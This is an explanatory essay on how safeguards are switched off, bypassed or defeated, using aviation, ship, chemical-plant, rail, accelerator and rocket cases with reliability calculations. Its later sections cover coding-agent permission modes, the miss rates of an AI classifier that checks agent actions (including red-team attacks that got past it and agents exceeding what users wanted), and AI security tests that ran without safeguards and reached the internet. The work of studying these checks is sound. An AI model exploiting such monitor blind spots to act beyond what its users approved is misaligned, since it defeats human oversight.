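The stall warning had its own switching condition. When the measured speed is below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid and cannot give the warning. An airliner is normally that slow only on the ground. In this case, the angle of attack had passed 40°, and the air struck the probes too steeply for them to measure the speed properly. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst. It came back when the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, so a pilot who trusted it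 could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The flight recorders establish the readings, the control law, the pilots' movements of the controls, the warnings and what the crew said. They do not establish what the pilots believed. As AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes, the pilots never mentioned the stall warning. BEA gives several possible reasons for this:

- The pilots had little practice with stalls and stall warnings, so they may not have recognised the sound.
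- The first, brief warnings may have seemed false.
- The display no longer showed the speed limits that would have confirmed the approaching stall.
- The pilots may have mistaken the shaking of a stall for a sign of flying too fast.
- The flight director, which shows a pilot how to steer, may have made a climb seem correct.
- The pilots may not have understood what it meant to be in alternate law without angle-of-attack protection.

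Only the last of these is mode confusion about the control law, and the evidence for it is weak. One co-pilot had read the law aloud, so at least he had noticed the change, though he may not have thought through what it implied. About a minute after the long warning began, the pilot flying said he thought they were going too fast, which suggests he misjudged the speed more than the protections. The warning's later silence may have misled the crew, but it cannot explain why they did not respond during the first 54 seconds.

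### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The pilots survived, so the investigators could ask them what they had expected the aircraft to do. The NTSB describes these steps:

1. The aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb.
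2. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. Moving the levers put the autothrottle into hold, a mode in which it does not control the airspeed.
4. The pilot lowered the nose to descend but left the levers at idle. At 500 feet the speed was correct, at 137 knots, but it kept falling and was down to about 103 knots just before the impact.
5. The crew tried to abandon the landing when the aircraft was below 100 feet, which was too late.

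All three causes of mode confusion were present. An action taken for another purpose changed the autothrottle's mode. The display showed the new mode, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it. The NTSB also found that the pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together to control speed. An armed 777 autothrottle can normally switch itself on when the aircraft becomes too slow, but not in hold mode.

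Boeing designed hold so that pilots could temporarily change the thrust by moving the levers. Roger Cox, an air safety investigator at the NTSB, explains that pilots of older models had to disconnect the autothrottle first. But hold also removes automatic speed control, and a pilot may forget that it is off.

The NTSB attributed the crash to more than mode confusion. Its statement of probable cause, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, lists the unintended loss of automatic speed control along with the badly managed descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and the delay in abandoning the landing. It also lists a contributing factor that made a mode error more likely, the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately. If the pilots had watched the speed and added thrust, they could have avoided the crash without knowing anything about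 hold.

### USS John S. McCain

A ship's operators can be wrong about which station has control. On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. The collision killed 10 people and injured 48, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

The crew was moving thrust control from the helm, the main steering station, to a neighbouring station called the lee helm when a sailor accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman found that the ship no longer responded and believed the steering had failed. But the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that steering was available throughout, only from a different station.

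The accidental transfer was possible because the crew was using a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against it. While they tried to deal with the supposed failure, a mismatch between the port and starboard throttles pushed the ship off course. A third station, near the stern, then took over the steering and briefly turned the rudder to port. These actions and the failure to hold course brought the destroyer into the tanker's path.

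The evidence for a false belief is stronger here than for Air France 447, because the helmsman reported a loss of steering and the investigators could compare that report with the actual state of the system. According to the findings that PassageMaker reproduces, the causes also included the design of the touch screens, which made the errors more likely, and written procedures that did not describe how to transfer control between stations.

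### How often pilots are surprised

Accidents give little idea of how common mode confusion is, because most cases end harmlessly. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) 29 findings and 18 recommendations on how crews use automation to manage the flight path. The group drew on safety data and data from ordinary operations, but measuring the rate of mode confusion per pilot requires a survey.

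*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) reports on a survey that asked 200 airline pilots, mainly from the Netherlands, about the last time they had said something like "What is it doing now?" An earlier paper on the same survey, by De Boer and Hurts, estimated about three such surprises per pilot per year. The typical pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights.

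In 90 per cent of cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one surprise led to damage. De Boer and Hurts estimated that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

These figures do not measure the rate of mode confusion, because some surprises have other causes, such as a fault or a typing error. The survey also relies on pilots' memory and misses any false belief they never discovered. A pilot can fly for months with a wrong idea of a mode without meeting the situation that exposes it.

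### Does the label explain anything?

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) object to many of the terms that investigators use for human error, including "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness", which they call folk models, or everyday ideas presented as scientific ones. Such a label replaces one broad, vague term with another instead of breaking it down into measurable parts. It is also hard to disprove, and people easily apply it to situations it was never meant for.

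Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, illustrates the problem with a circular argument that John Flach, another critic, had described earlier. An investigator says that a crew lost situation awareness because it was complacent. When asked for evidence of the complacency, the investigator cites the loss of situation awareness. Dekker argues that saying a crew "lost" awareness means only that people now know more than the crew did at the time.

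In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that a large body of experiments supports all three concepts in their title. Researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physical signs and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. Someone may understand a situation well and still act badly, or misunderstand it and escape harm by luck. They said that a concept is not a folk model if it gives predictions that an experiment could contradict.

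Another reply, *Broken components versus broken systems*, criticises Dekker for assuming only one version of situation awareness, as a breakable component inside a person's head. It argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. On the John S. McCain, for instance, the equipment held the information about which station was steering, but the helmsman did not.

De Boer and Dekker used their survey to test two explanations of automation surprises. Parasuraman and Manzey's model attributes them largely to excessive trust, which builds up as long as nothing contradicts it. The rival model, by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, says that people keep fitting what they see into an existing picture until the mismatch becomes too great. The survey seemed to favour the second model:

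- After their last surprise, 59 per cent of pilots trusted the automation as much as before.
- The pilots discovered 89 per cent of the surprises themselves, without an alert or a colleague's help.
- They mentioned excessive trust less often than other causes.

The first result is fair evidence against a strong version of the trust model. The second is weaker evidence, because people can report only the surprises they know about. The third may depend on how De Boer and Dekker calculated the percentages. Their figure of 12 per cent for excessive trust is 38 of the 315 reasons pilots gave, but their figure for the most common reason, a system malfunction, is a share of the 180 surprises. As a share of surprises, excessive trust comes to 21 per cent. If the 19 per cent they report for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots cited excessive trust slightly more often. De Boer and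 Dekker also interpret "system malfunction" as a sign that pilots misunderstood the system, although some systems may really have malfunctioned.

Dekker and Hollnagel's warning applies to mode confusion when the only evidence for it is the accident. It would be circular to say that the Air France pilots stalled the aircraft because they misunderstood alternate law, and then cite the stall as proof. The term is more useful when there is separate evidence of what the operators believed, such as the answers in Sarter and Woods's experiment, the interviews with the Asiana pilots or the helmsman's report. Even then, an investigator has to explain why the belief seemed reasonable at the time.

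### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, recommend fewer modes, especially fewer that change as a side effect of something else. Airlines teach only some of the modes in basic training, and not all pilots use all of them, so manufacturers could probably remove some with little loss. But the evidence for this comes from surveys and problems seen in simulators, not from a trial of the same cockpit with fewer modes. A mode that looks unnecessary may also have a use, as hold does. Before removing any modes, engineers can use software to search the logic for transitions likely to confuse people.

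Woods and Sarter say that telling pilots to watch the mode indications closely, or to call out changes, generally does not work, and the eye-tracking results suggest why. On Air France 447, a pilot did announce the change, and the aircraft still stalled. Pilots might also learn to ignore a sound that marked every change, because so many changes happen during a busy approach, although the sound would be hard to miss at first.

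Woods and Sarter would prefer displays that show what the automation will do next, modeled on the cockpit's moving map, which lets a pilot see at a glance where the aircraft is going. A similar picture of the planned climb or descent might have shown the Asiana pilot that flight level change would make the aircraft climb, but not necessarily that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed. In 1998 such displays were mostly a proposal that still needed testing.

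In Sarter and Woods's experiment, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate the mode that would follow a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Practice seems to help with common tasks but less with rare ones, such as abandoning a take-off at low speed, because ordinary flying gives pilots few chances to find out that they are wrong. Some pilots could also describe how the autothrottle worked but did not apply this knowledge when they needed it. Sarter and Woods therefore recommend that pilots practise unusual situations throughout their careers, not just learn more facts.

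The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, one of the two bodies behind the 2013 working group, concluded that it "has not been possible to mitigate" errors with flight management systems "completely through training" (quoted by De Boer and Dekker). After Asiana 214, the NTSB also called for more manual flying. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* notes that Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and that the pilot flying was experienced but lacked critical flying skills. More practice might help a pilot notice a falling speed and correct it in any mode, but this judgement is based on one accident, not a trial.

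Designers can also make safety depend less on what the operator believes. An autothrottle that could switch itself on at low speed in every mode might have saved Asiana 214, even though the pilot misunderstood hold mode. The John S. McCain's backup mode could have been designed to keep the safeguard against accidental transfer. After Air France 447, BEA asked regulators to review when the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. But a warning that stayed active below 60 knots would have to rely on angle-of-attack readings that may be wrong at such speeds, and a false warning could make a pilot push the nose down in normal flight.

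## Safeguards turned off on purpose

Mode confusion arises when operators don't know that a safeguard is off. In a bypass, at least one person knows, because they turned it off deliberately. Bypasses usually cause trouble later, when the situation changes and the safeguard is still off.

Many plants could not run without bypasses. Instrumentation Tools, a website for control engineers, lists testing, maintenance and start-up among the reasons to use them. A trip that stops a pump when the flow is too low would prevent the pump from starting, because nothing flows until the pump runs. To test a pressure sensor, a technician may have to feed it a false high reading, which would shut down the plant if the trip were active. Operators also disable nuisance trips, which keep stopping equipment for no apparent reason. Uber disabled the Volvo's emergency braking to keep two braking systems from interfering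 with each other.

### The rules for a bypass

IEC 61511, the international standard for protective systems in process plants, allows a plant to keep running with a protective device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. A compensating measure temporarily does the device's job, such as a worker who watches a pressure gauge and can stop the plant by hand. The clauses quoted in Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* also require limits on how the plant operates during the bypass, including how long the bypass may last. Kenexis, a consultancy that helps chemical companies design safeguards, stresses in a podcast on the standard that no device may stay in bypass forever.

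The plant must also control who can turn a safeguard off. The US version of the standard requires a key lock or password on bypass switches. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, adds that staff should not share these passwords openly. It also recommends enough duplicate equipment that technicians can repair one device without disabling the whole safeguard. In 2017, attackers were able to tamper with a plant's safety controller because someone had left its mode key in the wrong position.

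### What a bypass does to reliability

Consider a trip with a single channel, meaning one sensor, one logic unit and one valve, with no duplicates. Dangerous hidden faults appear at a rate λ, and technicians find and repair them at a test every T hours. If λT is small, the chance that a fault appears between two tests is about λT. The fault is equally likely to appear at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about

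λT/2.

For example, if λ is one fault per million hours and the test is run every year (8,760 hours), the result is about 0.0044, or one failure in 230 demands.

Engineers grade protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 on which each level is ten times stricter than the one below:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
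| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The trip in the example meets the figure for SIL 2, though each level also has requirements on design and management. If operators bypass the trip for 1 per cent of the time, or 88 hours a year, it fails every demand in those hours, which adds 0.01 to its probability of failure on demand. The total is then about 0.014, so the trip drops to SIL 1. To stay within SIL 2, the operators would have to bypass it for less than about 49 hours a year.

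A compensating measure can offset much of this, such as having a worker stand in for the trip. HSE assumes that a worker in a well-designed system responds correctly nine times out of ten. At that rate, the bypass adds only 0.001, which brings the total to about 0.0053, back in SIL 2.

Testing has a cost too if it requires a bypass. Suppose each test takes the trip out of service for eight hours. With yearly tests, the total is again about 0.0053. Monthly tests would find faults sooner, but the trip would be off for 1.1 per cent of the time, and the total would rise to 0.011. If h is the length of the bypass, the best interval is

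√(2h/λ),

which here is 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. More frequent testing would make this trip less reliable, unless the technicians could shorten the bypass.

All these averages hold only if a demand is no more likely during a bypass than at any other time. Demands are often more likely at start-up, because temperatures and flows are changing and operators are doing things they rarely do. If one demand in ten comes during start-up and the trip is always bypassed then, the trip will fail on at least one demand in ten, however short the start-up is.

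### Bayer CropScience: a start-up with the interlocks off

An interlock is a safeguard that blocks an action until certain conditions hold. On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded during start-up at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, with two of its interlocks bypassed. Two workers died, and eight more people were injured according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). The authorities told over 40,000 residents to stay indoors. Debris struck the steel shield around a nearby tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, but the tank survived.

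The vessel, called the residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent, a reaction that gives off heat. At about 135 °C, methomyl broke down almost as fast as it arrived, so little built up. In a cold vessel it would build up and could then react all at once. The interlocks therefore kept the feed valve shut unless the solvent was hot enough, the pressure was within its limit and the liquid was circulating.

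The plant's equipment could not meet the temperature condition. Engineers had first set the minimum at 85 °C, found this too low to break down enough methomyl, and added a heater to reach 135 °C. But operators told the investigators that the heater only reached about 130 °C. Some of them therefore routinely bypassed the interlock, opened the valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cool, and let the reaction supply the remaining heat.

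In August 2008 the plant was starting up with a new control system and a new residue treater. Nobody had filled the treater with clean solvent or heated it. The operators bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock in bypass. At about 4 am an operator opened the valve, and methomyl solution trickled into the nearly empty vessel for the next 14 hours. When the circulation pump started at 6:14 pm, the liquid was at only 60 to 65 °C. It then grew hotter from the heat given off by the methomyl. The operator thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed. The vessel burst at 10:33 pm. Its contents had been at least 40 per cent methomyl, but its cooler could handle an average of only about 0.5 per cent.

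The usual bypass switched off the whole temperature check, although only the last few degrees were a problem, so a vessel at 65 °C passed as easily as one at 130 °C. A threshold of 125 °C, if engineers had found it safe, would have allowed the usual start-up and still kept the valve shut that morning. Repairing or replacing the heater would have removed the reason for the bypass.

Bypassing a safety interlock required a password that the operators did not have, but supervisors commonly left their accounts logged in so that operators could get around troublesome safeguards during start-up. A hazard study in 2005 had noted that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system, but it recommended nothing to stop them. It also assumed that the interlocks would be active whenever the plant needed them.

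The operators also bypassed a trip that kept stopping the centrifuges because the liquid level was too high, and they ran the centrifuges by hand. The centrifuges were supposed to separate methomyl crystals from the solvent, but an incorrect mix of solvents had kept the methomyl from crystallising. This had raised the liquid level, and the dissolved methomyl was on its way to the residue treater. The trips, which looked like a nuisance, were an early sign of the problem that destroyed the vessel.

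The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also blames poor training on the new system, faulty equipment and an inadequate check before start-up. Laboratory samples had contained up to eight times the permitted amount of methomyl, but the staff did not review the results. But the board calls the temperature and circulation interlocks the most important protection against a build-up of methomyl. Either one would have kept the valve shut at 4 am, when the treater was cold and its pump was off.

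### Santiago de Compostela: a protection that ended too soon

On 24 July 2013 a train derailed on a curve near Santiago de Compostela in Spain, killing 80 people. It was travelling at 179 km/h where the limit was 80. The more protective of its two control systems was off, but that system might not have prevented the accident.

The train had equipment for ERTMS, the European system that monitors a train's speed and brakes the train if it goes too fast. It also had ASFA, an older Spanish system, which on this line let the train run at up to 200 km/h and did not enforce the lower limit on the curve.

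The train company, Renfe, had a safety reason for turning ERTMS off. Its new trains began using the system on this line in June 2012, but their software was incompatible with the track equipment. According to the Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013* (2014), trains sometimes missed the first group of track beacons, where they should have changed from ASFA to ERTMS. They then ran for a fifth of the line without ASFA or full ERTMS supervision. After a week, Renfe asked Adif, which manages the track, for permission to run on ASFA alone, and Adif agreed two days later.

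Trenvista, a rail website, says the permission was initially for one month. ERTMS was still off when the train derailed 13 months later. The manufacturer had delivered new software in November 2012, and trials until April 2013 went well, but trains could still miss the beacons. Another solution was being studied in March 2014.

Even with ERTMS on, the driver would have been responsible for slowing down, because the system's coverage towards Santiago ended about 4 km before the curve. The only difference would have been that the driver had to press a button to confirm leaving the system, or the train would have braked.

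The prompt would have come during the driver's 100-second phone call with the train manager, which the commission considers a contributory cause. Eight seconds into the call, the driver pressed another button to acknowledge a section of track without electric power, and still forgot the curve. The driver might have confirmed the exit from ERTMS just as automatically. If the driver had missed the prompt, though, the train would have braked suddenly, which would have been hard to ignore. A rough calculation from the recorded braking rate suggests that the driver needed to apply the emergency brake about 1.3 km before the curve to enter it at 80 km/h, but the driver applied it 219 m before.

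ERTMS could have enforced the limit only if Renfe had used it and Adif had extended it to the curve. ASFA beacons that checked the train's speed before the curve would have worked without either change, but the rules did not require them for permanent speed limits. The safety case for the line relied on the driver to obey the speed table: "This risk shall be exported to the driver." A senior driver had assessed the danger of the curve in December 2011. At least nine people at Renfe knew of the assessment, but there is no record that it reached the company's safety management or Adif. After the accident, the commission recommended beacons that make trains brake before large drops in the speed limit.

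Global Railway Review reports that the European Railway Agency questioned the investigation's independence because staff from Adif and Renfe took part. Both companies could benefit from a finding that turning ERTMS off had made no difference. The finding that ERTMS would not have limited the speed on the curve depends mainly on where its coverage ended, which is easy to check, but it is harder to be sure that the button would not have helped.

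### Bypasses that cancel themselves

At Bayer and on the Spanish railway, a bypass stayed active until someone turned it off. Designers can instead allow a bypass only while the conditions that justify it hold.

Each beam in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, can store enough energy to melt half a tonne of copper. An interlock lets the beam circulate only while many systems, such as those that monitor the magnets and the vacuum, all give permission. If any system withdraws permission, the interlock sends the beam into a block that absorbs it. Operators setting up the machine sometimes need to run a beam while one of these systems is not ready, so they can mask some of the inputs, which makes the interlock ignore them.

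A mask works only while the beam is too weak to do damage. The control system determines this from the measured number of protons and their energy, and the permitted number falls as the energy rises. Once the beam exceeds the limit, the masked inputs take effect again. An operator who forgets to remove a mask may therefore lose the beam and some working time, but cannot leave the masked safeguards off when the beam is dangerous. This safety limit depends on correct beam measurements, so the measurements need as much protection against faults as the interlock itself.

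Nuclear plants use the same principle. In many pressurised-water reactors, low pressure in the cooling circuit automatically starts emergency water injection, because it may mean that the circuit is leaking. Operators lower the pressure on purpose when they shut the reactor down, and they can block the automatic start once the pressure is below a set value. If the pressure rises above that value again, the system removes the block automatically. IEEE 603, the US standard for nuclear safety systems, requires that if conditions no longer permit a bypass of this kind, the system must remove it, restore the conditions that permit it or start the safety function.

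A similar rule at Bayer could have allowed a bypass only within 10 degrees of the target temperature. For the Spanish trains, an automatic time limit would have forced Renfe and Adif to decide again after a month. The limit could not have fixed ERTMS, so they would have had to renew the permission, use other trains or cancel services. A bypass that ends automatically is most useful when the safeguard can work again as soon as the bypass ends.

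### Permission modes in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It can delete work or send private data to the wrong place, so a common safeguard is to ask the user before it acts. Permission modes determine when it has to ask. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, describes several:

| Mode | What the agent may do |
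|---|---|
| Plan | Read files and run commands that only read, but not edit the source files |
| Manual | Run commands or change files only after asking |
| Accept edits | Edit files and run common file commands in the working folder without asking |
| Auto | Act without asking if an automated check finds the action acceptable |
| Don't ask | Take only actions that the user has approved in advance, with no prompts for the rest |
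| Bypass permissions | Act without asking and without the automated check |

Users can't always tell from a mode's name which safeguards are active. Anthropic says Claude Code never automatically approves changes to certain protected files, except in bypass mode and in plan sessions that the user started with bypass mode available. The same file can therefore have different protection in two plan sessions.

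Manual mode has the same weakness as a plant alarm that sounds too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading them. But many users have tried to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Some of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything.

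Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is active, just as the LHC's interlock ignores masks once the beam is dangerous. But the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### How often auto mode errs

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, since a user can usually undo such edits. Other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable. Its first stage is a fast filter that flags anything suspicious. A slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and decides which to block.

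Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, real cases | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not permit overwriting its history.

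A false alarm usually causes little disruption, because the agent gets the reason for the block and looks for another way. An agent that takes 250 ordinary actions would trigger one false alarm on average. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code falls back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, after comparing it with human approval. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode stopped 937 (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

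Human review of what auto mode allowed would have added little, since the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that it let through. But they were working in an artificial environment where a mistake could not harm their own projects, and people may be more careful with work they value. Anthropic also conducted the study itself, on a product it sells. It still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when changing important live systems.

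Other tests give very different error rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of an earlier version of auto mode with 128 scenarios. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's permission (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. It missed 70 per cent among the types of action that go to the classifier. The scenarios varied how much damage an action could do and how risky its surroundings were, so these figures do not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use. But they suggest that auto mode is much weaker in some situations than Anthropic's averages imply, and that some harmful actions never reach the classifier.

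The check's reliability also matters less if many users turn it off. Suppose a quarter of sessions run in bypass mode, the rest run in auto mode with a miss rate of 11 per cent, and dangerous actions are equally common in both. About a third of all dangerous actions then go through. Halving the classifier's misses would reduce this to 29 per cent, while halving bypass sessions would reduce it to 22 per cent. A slightly less strict check could therefore be safer overall if fewer users got annoyed and chose bypass mode.

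### AI tests that were not isolated

Evaluators sometimes turn off an AI model's safeguards to find out what it can do without them. This is standard practice in cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that it was intentional in the tests described here. Isolating the test from the internet is meant to compensate for the missing safeguards.

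*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which a misconfiguration connected tests to the open internet. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, and the same outside partner had built all four. Anthropic notified the outside parties affected and believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

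The mistake was also hard to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed an incident from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August. A wider search, of about 481 million records, found no other incidents as serious.

The evaluators had turned off the safeguards because they believed the tests were isolated, whereas the LHC's masks depend on a measurement of the beam. A test system could similarly check its isolation by trying to reach an outside address before and during each run, and stop if it got an answer. This would catch a simple misconfiguration but could miss a less obvious route to the internet, so the network would still have to block outside traffic. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

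## One cause that disables several safeguards

A common-cause failure can disable several safeguards at once without anyone intending it, whereas a bypass disables a safeguard that someone has chosen to turn off. The switching layer is a natural source of common-cause failures because every safeguard it controls depends on it.

*Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), a report by Sweden's two nuclear regulators, SKI and SSI, describes how one faulty sensor disabled safeguards at the Forsmark 2 reactor in 2006, during a restart after refuelling. The reactor's monitoring system switched from a low-power range to a full-power range when the mean reading of its neutron detectors passed a set level. One detector short-circuited and read 500 per cent, its maximum, which raised the mean above that level. The low-power monitoring could then no longer trigger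 any safety action, although the reactor was only starting up. For example, if seven detectors read 1 per cent and an eighth reads 500, the mean is 63 per cent, but the median is 1.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, divide a shared cause into two parts. The root cause starts the trouble, and a coupling factor, such as identical hardware, exposes several components to it. Apart from the switching layer, safeguards may share:

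- **Power.** Two safeguards on one supply stop together when it fails.
- **Software.** Two computers running the same program fail on the same input.
- **Data.** Safeguards can act on the same false value, as when two frozen sensors agree with each other.
- **Maintenance.** Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, describe a plant where several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. Workers had recently overhauled the hydraulic unit that powered them all, and had probably left air in the lines.
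- **Design assumptions.** If engineers underestimate how high a voltage can rise, they may fit every channel with equipment that cannot survive it.

### The beta-factor model

The most common way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from shared causes and disable all the channels at once, and that the other failures are independent.

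Take two channels, either of which can prevent the harm. Each develops hidden faults at a rate λ, and technicians test both every T hours. At a time t after a test, the chance that both have failed independently is about ((1 − β)λt)², which averages ((1 − β)λT)²/3 over the interval. Shared failures act like the failures of a single channel with rate βλ, so they add βλT/2, by the same reasoning as for the single trip in the discussion of bypasses. The pair's probability of failure on demand is therefore about

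((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

With one fault per million hours and a yearly test, λT is 0.00876, and a single channel fails once in about 230 demands. The pair does better, but how much better depends mostly on β:

| β | Probability of failure on demand | One failure in | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000026 | 39,000 demands | 171 times |
| 1% | 0.000069 | 14,500 demands | 64 times |
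| 5% | 0.00024 | 4,100 demands | 18 times |
| 15% | 0.00068 | 1,500 demands | 6 times |

When β is 5 per cent, the pair fails more than nine times as often as it would without a shared cause, and shared causes account for about 90 per cent of its failures. Adding a third or fourth channel would hardly help, because it reduces only independent failures. In this model, a group of any size can be at most 1/β times as reliable as a single channel, or 20 times here. This limit is pessimistic for large groups, since a real shared cause often disables only some of the channels.

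### Where β comes from

Engineers set β by judgement, by checklist or from failure records. The checklist in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions on topics such as separation, training and testing. It gives β values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for logic units and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous, that nobody has explained the scores, and that correcting one or two weaknesses does not change the result.

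Failure records suggest that the usual values are too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. Their values for the main types of equipment were 11 to 20 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the industry's handbook.

Even with good records, β depends on how one counts failures. Of the level transmitters' 54 dangerous hidden failures, 41 were single failures and 13 came from three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Counting all 13 gives 13/54, or 24 per cent. Counting each event as two failures gives 6/47, or 13 per cent. A third method, which accounts for group size, gives 18 per cent. The estimates differ mainly because one event disabled nine transmitters.

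The study may overstate β for a particular safeguard, because it counted failures with the same cause even when the components belonged to different safety functions. It also left out logic units, which had too few usable records. Engineers therefore still rely largely on judgement and checklists for the part of the system that does the switching.

### Ariane 5: a backup with the same fault

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Two inertial reference units, with identical hardware and software, measured its orientation and motion. One was active, and the main computer was supposed to switch to the other if the active one failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) sets out what happened about 37 seconds into the flight sequence:

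1. Both units were still running a function that aligns them before launch. Its results mean nothing after lift-off.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, the rocket the software came from. A number related to that speed became too large for the 16-bit integer that had to hold it, which can go no higher than 32,767.
3. The backup unit detected the error and shut down its processor, as its specification required.
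4. The active unit did the same one data cycle later, after 72 milliseconds.
5. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It read the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply, the boosters began to tear away, and the self-destruct system fired.

Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the fault is a random hardware failure, because the other unit is probably healthy. The board found that the Ariane programme had planned only for failures of this kind. The software fault was present in both units, so a third unit running the same software would have failed too.

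The alignment function was still running because of a requirement for Ariane 4. On that rocket, the function let the launch team restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more, and they had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers preferred not to change software that worked. A switching condition that turned the function off at lift-off would have prevented the accident.

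The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They believed the horizontal value had a large safety margin, but there is no evidence that they checked this against Ariane 5's planned trajectory. Full simulations of the flight used software models in place of the two units. The board concluded that a ground test feeding simulated flight signals to a real unit would have exposed the fault.

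### Forsmark 1: one surge, two lost supplies

Forsmark 1, next to the reactor with the faulty detector, had four sets of emergency equipment, called trains. Each train had a diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses batteries to keep essential equipment running. Each could provide half of what the plant would need in the worst accident it was designed for, so two trains were enough.

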